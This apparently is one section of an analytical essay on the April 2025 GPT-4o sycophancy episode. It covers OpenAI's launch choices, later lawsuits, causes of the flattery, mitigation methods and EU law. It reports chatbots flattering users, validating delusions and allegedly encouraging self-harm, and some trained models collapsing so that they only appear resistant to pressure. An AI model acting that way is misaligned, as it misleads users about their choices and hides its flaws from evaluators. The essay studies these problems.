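Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat. The results for this update generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, so they did not check for flattery of ordinary users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

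OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety with users. Users preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, and four employees said users were also more likely to return to it daily.

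OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off" and worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report instead that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

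Both versions could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally reporting it. But one suggests that OpenAI missed the problem, while the other suggests that the company launched the model after its own specialists had identified it.

OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it should have paid more attention to the testers.

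OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to trying models early, and publish the known limitations of each update. The first two promises matter most to the question of indifference to reasons, because they let a judgement about what is good for users overrule what users say they like.

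Some promises in the first account still rely on approval. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let people choose among several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide than a thumbs-up given seconds after a compliment, but a person can be happy for years with an adviser who never contradicts them. More personalisation could also worsen the problem, as it did in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

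### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI restored a version from late March. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version among them. They report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding. The restored version was again the default model, used by hundreds of millions of people.

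In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again, then retired it in February 2026, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026).

Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Altman said that month that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues. Customers could soon choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

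*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a later audit of chatbots, found that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, and it was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. The audit concerns conversations that feed delusions, so these rates may not apply to everyday requests.

The researchers also tested both models through OpenAI's interface for software developers. They compared their results from early October with those of a benchmark from mid-August. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, but GPT-5's behaviour had completely reversed. A test of a chatbot may therefore be out of date within two months, even if the model's name has not changed.

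*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares many models by release date. Every model gave more considerations in favour of participants' views than against them. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but the rise since 2024 is small enough that it could be due to chance. About 65 per cent of the models were less sycophantic than the study's baseline, an average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's models were somewhat more sycophantic than most. The comparison provides no evidence that the April update began a general rise in sycophancy, or that the industry has since solved the problem.

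### The episode in court

In July 2025 Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* used the April update to explain sycophancy and to identify areas that might need more oversight. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations, regardless of truth or safety".

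This is close to Klenk's definition of manipulation, except that the state alleges OpenAI did it on purpose. The company describes an accident, which could also count as manipulation on Klenk's functional reading.

The complaint's evidence for the allegation includes a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence unless we know how often "yes" was the right answer.

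Later in June, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the subpoena covers user engagement and retention, deep learning models and "model sycophancy". The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter, connects the sycophancy item to the April update in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. If OpenAI has to hand over records of how it weighted its reward signals, the investigators may learn more about the cause of the flattery than anyone outside the company knows now.

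Private lawsuits concern GPT-4o more broadly. In July 2026 Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, claimed that the model had validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ and later encouraged him to end his life. He survived an overdose. Reuters mentions the April update as background but does not say which version of GPT-4o he was using. A court could find that GPT-4o harmed him without deciding whether thumbs ratings contributed.

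On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

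### Whether approval data caused the flattery

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it by retraining the model without the thumbs signal, because they do not have the training data, the reward signals or their weights. In its longer account, OpenAI calls the explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each of the changes "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but this was the conclusion of the company's own teams.

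OpenAI says that user feedback (thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings), memory and fresher data each looked beneficial individually, but the model it released combined these changes with others. To find the cause, it would have to train all eight versions that include or omit each of the three changes, and give them the same test for sycophancy. If flattery rose in every version trained on the ratings and in none without them, the ratings would be the likely cause. If it rose only when the ratings were combined with memory, blaming either one alone would be misleading. OpenAI has not published such an experiment.

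No independent team seems to have compared the withdrawn version with the ones before and after it. It was ChatGPT's default for only about four days, and few researchers would have had a test ready. Users' recollections are a poor substitute for such a comparison. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users on Reddit compared releases, asked other chatbots and posed as someone else to see whether the answer changed. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o "maintained objectivity and wasn't sycophantic". If this user meant the 2025 update, the comment contradicts OpenAI's account.

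Other causes are possible. When the complaints began, some people suspected the system prompt, and the website MacStories pointed to a change in it that might have been responsible. OpenAI's emergency edit to the prompt reduced much of the harm, which shows that instructions can restrain flattery but not that they caused it. Memory is another possible cause, since OpenAI says that it sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though the company has no evidence that it does so broadly.

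The problem also predated the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's accounts, argues that the update made an existing pattern much worse, and cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The thumbs signal added in April cannot explain the model's behavior in March, but earlier training on human ratings might.

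Approval affected the outcome in a second way, for which the evidence is better. OpenAI chose to release HH because users liked it, according to both the company and the employees interviewed by The New York Times. Even if the thumbs signal turned out not to have contributed to the flattery, the company would still have selected a flattering model for its popularity.

### Popularity against the testers' judgement

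To critics of approval training, the most damaging part of the story is that OpenAI chose HH because users preferred it and came back more often. HH was one of several candidates that did well on intelligence and safety. The people whose job was to judge whether its tone was good for users had doubts, but the company went ahead anyway.

OpenAI could reply that it treats popularity as evidence of quality. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. This applies the defence of indirect reason-tracking to a whole product, and it is often reasonable, since people do stop using tools that give them bad answers. But HH brought people back more often, and OpenAI later judged it a worse adviser. The company had relied on a measure that could not distinguish usefulness from flattery over the judgement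 of a group of people who perhaps could.

A defender of approval training can point out that human judgement also caught the mistake, which would not have happened if people simply liked being flattered. Testers noticed something wrong before the launch, and users objected within hours of it. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the model, even though it had won its A/B tests.

Both the A/B testers and the people who objected were giving human feedback, but only the objectors were in a good position to notice that the praise had nothing to do with the merits. Someone who asks about a soggy cereal cafe as a joke has no hopes for the business, so the praise is obviously unearned. When users posted such replies online, readers could see that the chatbot was telling many other people that they were geniuses too. A user who privately receives one warm reply about a cherished plan sees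 none of this and may well click thumbs-up.

Even so, users' objections were an unreliable corrective. They led OpenAI to withdraw HH, which praised people so crudely that it became a joke, but not the March version, which remained the default until August. When GPT-5 replaced that version, many of the complaints were that the new model validated people too little. Some of those users may have missed warmth rather than flattery, which are easy to confuse in a complaint. But a company that acted on both sets of complaints would have withdrawn HH for validating people too much and then made GPT-5 more validating.

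## Whether developers are careless in choosing approval as the objective

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update mostly describes the company's own choices. Staff added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, set the weights, decided which tests could stop a launch, and went ahead despite some testers' doubts. A chatbot trained on approval may be indifferent to reasons, but people at the company chose approval as the objective.

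Klenk also considers whoever uses the tool. In his example of automatic web-page tests, the page's owner may be acting manipulatively without meaning to trick anyone. A company that launches whichever chatbot its users like best could be doing the same.

### Indifference, negligence and intent

The charge has to concern how companies make decisions, since companies do not have feelings about reasons. An organisation is institutionally indifferent to reasons if none of the measures it uses to decide what to train and launch depends on whether users get good reasons.

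Suppose a company has two versions of a chatbot and tests both on 100 business plans with a fatal flaw, like the breakfast van.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who prefer it | 58% | 42% |
| Plans in which it points out the flaw | 60% | 85% |

A company that records only the first row launches A, and so does one that records both rows but chooses by popularity. A company that refuses to launch anything below 80 per cent on the second row launches B. Staff who see both rows may care a great deal about the flawed plans, but if the company always chooses by popularity, their concern makes no difference to users.

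Negligence is a failure to take due care, and courts often judge it by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. A company can be negligent without being indifferent, for example if it runs a good flattery test, one that can stop a launch, on the wrong version of the model. It can also be indifferent while taking great care over everything else, such as screening for dangerous content and training its annotators.

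Intent to mislead is a more serious charge than indifference or negligence, because only intent requires someone at the company to want users to believe something false. Florida's complaint against OpenAI comes close to alleging such intent.

### What developers knew and stood to gain

The main evidence of carelessness is that researchers described the problem early. *Truthful AI* warned in 2021 that training on people's reactions could favour appealing text over true text in some tasks. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 Sharma's team showed that raters sometimes prefer a persuasive falsehood to a correction, and Jerry Wei and colleagues published a simple way to train sycophancy out of models.

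OpenAI cannot plausibly claim it was unaware of sycophancy, since it had also written down the aim of avoiding it. The Decoder reported that, under a February 2025 version of the Model Spec, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI published early results on how well its models followed the document. About two months later, it released the GPT-4o update without a sycophancy test among its launch checks.

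The developer also stood to gain from flattery. People in Cheng's experiments were more willing to return to a chatbot that affirmed them, and a company that sells subscriptions benefits from a growing audience.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists three goals, one of which is to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. That gives OpenAI a stronger reason to remove flattery that ends up in the news than to remove flattery that users enjoy in private and never report.

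OpenAI's later updates give some support to both sides. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's notices, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 directly reflected user feedback about tone and conversational flow. Another update on 16 March reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", which tempts people to send another message. OpenAI did not explain where the phrasing came from, so outsiders cannot tell whether ratings caused it. But a company interested only in keeping people talking would have had little reason to reduce it.

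### The developers' defence

A developer can answer that ratings were the best available measure of helpfulness, since no program can check whether someone should leave a salaried job the way it can check the answer to a maths problem. In a related argument about rules, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that an intelligent model can often work out what to do where success has an objective test, but that much of a chatbot's behaviour depends on value judgements that intelligence alone does not settle. Without human ratings, a developer would have to rely on its own staff's taste or on an AI judge that had learned its taste elsewhere.

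This defence works well for the first chatbots. OpenAI's early models became more truthful after training on human demonstrations and rankings. The defence works less well for decisions made after researchers had shown where ratings go wrong. By 2025 a developer could reasonably keep using approval, but needed some other measure to catch its known failures.

Developers also point to their published rules. OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit them. Its rules let models adjust their tone to hints from the user, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. This is meant to stop a model from drifting unnoticed towards a user's opinion.

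OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including honesty and respect for people's ability to make their own decisions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model may adopt a particular point of view when the user asks for one, but must not infer that wish merely from what it thinks the user wants to hear. This would rule out a chatbot that defends whichever answer its user already leans towards. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user comparing job offers earlier mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may take that into account if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it, which is close to what Klenk means by revealing reasons.

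Anthropic's constitution, the principles the company uses to train Claude, goes further on manipulation. It prohibits influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and it allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant. A chatbot that followed this rule would pass most of Klenk's test, since it would have to choose its methods partly for their relevance to the question.

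In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. He regrets that the October revision dropped passages asking the model to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI had classed as style. Infobae reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style guidance because it thinks style should follow each user's preferences, as shown by their comments and context. That is sensible for length and formality. But warmth is also a matter of style, and Cheng's experiments suggest that a developer cannot rely on changes of tone to prevent harm if the verdict itself is flattering.

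OpenAI has also surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it in places where they did not. Someone could support a rule against flattery in a survey and still give a thumbs-up to a flattering reply, so the survey gives OpenAI better evidence of what people want from an adviser than thumbs-up ratings do.

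OpenAI describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the intended behaviour but not how the company produces it. A developer could therefore publish even a good rule against sycophancy and still reward sycophancy in training. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that breaks the rules, and says it treats this as a serious bug.

### Comparing the rules with the results

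OpenAI published its own test of the Model Spec in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations, each with a short rubric explaining what following the rules would mean in that case. GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, scored each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a reply as compliant only if its median score was 6 or 7.

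| Model | Replies that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models did clearly better than GPT-4o, although GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly lower than GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the rise to changes OpenAI made to its rules after training the older models.

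These figures are not much use for judging sycophancy. The 596 conversations cover 225 requirements, or fewer than three each on average, and the researchers did not publish a figure for sycophancy alone. They mostly used simple, everyday requests, while sycophancy tends to appear when users push back or talk for weeks. Guo and Wolfe call the results a low-resolution view and say that OpenAI has more detailed tests of particular problems. An outside audit found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o in conversations about delusions, but still more likely to flatter than to push back.

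OpenAI keeps adjusting the behaviour. In August 2026 it clarified how models should respond to false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On the day it published the October revision, it also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce "overly flattering language", as Releasebot records. The change applied to users who were on the free and cheapest plans or not signed in. On the Plus and Pro plans it applied only to the model that takes over when a subscriber runs out of messages. The main paid model may already have flattered less, but OpenAI gave no measurements. Eighteen months after the withdrawn update, the company still found too much flattery in the version that many people use. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits current models do not yet fully reflect the new rules.

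*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' written rules, lists empathy and "rational optimism" among the traits that OpenAI's rules asked for at the time. A model that has to be optimistic, empathetic and candid about a failing business plan needs an order of priority for when these conflict. For the van, candour about the £70 daily loss has to come first, but the ratings may teach the model a different order.

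### Changing the ratings

Whether a developer was careless depends partly on what else it could have done. The simplest alternative is to have people rate only replies to other people's questions. Outside raters have no savings or pride at stake, and in two of the three datasets that Bhattacharjee's team examined, they showed little or no preference for replies that agreed with invalid moral claims.

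Independent raters cost money, and they often know less about the user's situation than the user does. They can also be fooled by persuasive falsehoods and do not reliably reject unwarranted agreement. A developer could get the benefits of both user and independent ratings by using thumbs-down clicks to find conversations that went wrong, then asking independent raters to judge what a better reply would have been.

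Developers could also balance the preference data according to whether the user is right. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. In 800 of them the user is right, and raters choose agreement 75 per cent of the time. In the other 200 the user is wrong, and raters choose agreement 45 per cent of the time. Raters therefore choose agreement in 690 of the 1,000 comparisons. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two cases would learn to score agreement about 0.8 points higher, even when the user is wrong.

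If the developer gave equal weight to the two groups, agreement would win 60 per cent of the time and its advantage would fall to about 0.4 points. To remove the advantage, raters would have to choose agreement with mistaken users only 25 per cent of the time. Equal weighting therefore reduces the reward for agreement, but raters would still need to notice errors. It also requires someone to label each claim as right or wrong, which is difficult in the quarrels where flattery does most harm.

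Wei's 2023 method avoids the raters' errors by using questions with known answers. The developer adds an invented user's opinion to each question and trains the model to give the correct answer regardless of that opinion. The method takes few resources and was available well before the GPT-4o update. However, it needs correct answers, and Chen and colleagues (2024) warned that such training can damage a model's general abilities. They proposed adjusting only the parts of the model responsible for sycophancy.

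Shapira's penalty for agreement, which also depends on knowing which beliefs are false, has yet to go through a full training run.

### Writing the standard down

A written rubric can directly require reasons. For the van, the reply might have to mention that one driver can serve only 40 customers and calculate the loss. An AI judge applying this rubric would mark down both the flattering reply and one that merely said the plan would fail.

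Good rubrics are hard to write. In Bhattacharjee's experiment, rubrics built on attractive values such as social harmony encouraged inappropriate agreement. Guo and Wolfe's team checked its rubrics by writing sample replies, having people label them as compliant or not, and testing whether the rubric led to the same verdict. A developer could also use that procedure for training, but it takes staff time for every kind of question. OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover everything users ask. In thezvi's view, many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach little about hard cases. A rubric against flattery would have the same weakness if all its examples were as absurd as the soggy cereal cafe.

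### Rewarding honest answers without a rater

Developers can also reward honest answers without anyone judging them. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for survey questions whose answers nobody can check. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The scoring favours answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

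The idea behind it is that people take their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes an answer expects it to be more common than the group will predict. People who want a high score should therefore say what they believe.

Mytsyk and colleagues had a model write 64 replies to the same question and treated them as 64 respondents. The score of a reply that gives answer $a$ is

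$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_a}{\bar{y}_a} \;+\; \sum_k \bar{x}_k \log\frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of replies that gave answer $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share, and $y_k$ is this reply's own prediction. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, so it rewards accuracy.

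Suppose the user insists that unused muscle turns into fat and asks whether this is true. Of the 64 replies, 48 (75 per cent) answer "false" and 16 side with the user. If every reply predicted that 65 per cent would answer "false", that answer is more common than expected. The honest replies score about +0.12 and the sycophantic ones about −0.36, so training makes sycophantic replies rarer without anyone supplying the correct answer.

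If every reply had instead predicted that 85 per cent would answer "false", the same 16 sycophantic replies would have been more common than predicted. They would score +0.48 and the honest ones −0.16. The method therefore cannot work until the predictions become accurate. The researchers expected sycophancy to rise at first while the predictions improved, and it did in four of five experiments. If all 64 replies side with the user and predict that everyone will, every score is zero and provides no training signal.

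The main test used a small model, SmolLM3-3B, and 1,000 true-or-false questions, 100 of which the researchers held back. They asked each question with and without a user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed. That rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent.

The method did less well on the other four small models. With the ordinary prompt, three of them changed their answers slightly more often after training. The fourth, Phi-3, improved, but only after the researchers consulted the correct answers to choose a saved version, because the automatically chosen one gave the same answer every time. SmolLM3 also gave the same answer every time when they removed the reward for accurate predictions. The researchers ran each experiment once, and they cannot explain why a reward for predictions alone worked nearly as well as the full score.

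Mytsyk and colleagues also compared their method with Wei's. Wei's method left SmolLM3 changing its answer on only 1 per cent of questions and used about one eightieth of the computing. Mytsyk's method makes most sense where correct answers are scarce, but even there it rewards the model for reporting what it believes, so a model with a mistaken belief would keep it. The training also scored replies only on a true-or-false answer and a percentage, so it did not reward good explanations.

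### Tests that can stop a launch

A developer can refuse to launch a model that flatters too much, whatever signal it trains on. The launch decision then depends on something other than approval, a check that an institutionally indifferent company lacks. This check would have been possible in April 2025, since Anthropic's sycophancy test was already more than two years old.

A careless test for flattery could also do harm. The collapsed versions of SmolLM3 and Phi-3 never changed their answers under pressure, so they looked perfectly resistant to flattery while getting about half the questions wrong. A chatbot that called every business plan hopeless would pass a test that included only bad plans. The test has to include sound plans and users who are right, and developers have to repeat it after updates, because one audit found that GPT-5's behaviour reversed within two months.

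Blocking a launch can mean holding back a model that is better at maths, or losing users to a competitor with a friendlier chatbot. This explains why a company might hesitate to block one, but in 2025 the effort of testing a model was small compared with the harm of flattering hundreds of millions of people.

Choosing approval as one signal among several was reasonable, particularly in the early years. But OpenAI let it outweigh specialists' doubts about a launch, and had no test for a problem that its own rules described. That decision looks like institutional indifference, and probably negligence. Proving intent to mislead would require evidence from inside the company. OpenAI has since promised that such problems can block a launch, but it has not published the thresholds or named a model that failed.

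### The law on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

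The words "or the effect" matter for approval training because a regulator need not show that a developer set out to distort anyone's behaviour. According to the Act's introductory text, the developer need not intend significant harm either. But a company could still argue that flattery is an accidental product of its ratings and therefore not "purposefully" manipulative. Klenk's functional reading suggests that if training kept the flattery because of its effect on users, that effect is its purpose, whatever the staff had in mind, though regulators may not accept a philosopher's definition of purpose.

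In other ways the ban is narrower than Klenk's criterion, which does not require harm. If the van's owner invested £40,000 because a chatbot praised the plan, a regulator would have to show the praise changed the decision. If the owner would have gone ahead anyway, the chatbot might still have manipulated them in Klenk's sense without breaking the law.

According to its introductory text, the Act's ban also covers manipulative techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist. Klenk objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, partly because that definition shifts the burden of spotting manipulation from the manipulator to the victim. Under the Act, a label telling users that human ratings shaped the replies would not necessarily protect a developer.

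In the United States, state attorneys general have relied mainly on general consumer-protection laws. In December 2025 dozens of them wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies, asking them to test models for harmful sycophantic outputs before release. Florida's lawsuit, the subpoena from 42 states and the lawsuits from eight more states followed in 2026. Under many of these laws, a state can prove deception without proving that the company meant to deceive.

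Published rules can therefore be used against the companies that write them. If OpenAI says it optimises for users' benefit and not for time on the site, a state can compare that statement with the company's records of how it weighted its signals and decided what to launch. This gives companies a reason to act consistently with their statements, though a cautious company might promise less instead.

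Klenk does not assume that AI designers have moral motives, since regulation can give them practical motives. A developer that tested for flattery only to avoid a fine would not value reasons for their own sake. But if a bad test result could stop a launch, the developer would no longer be institutionally indifferent, and the van's owner would be more likely to hear about the limit of 40 deliveries.
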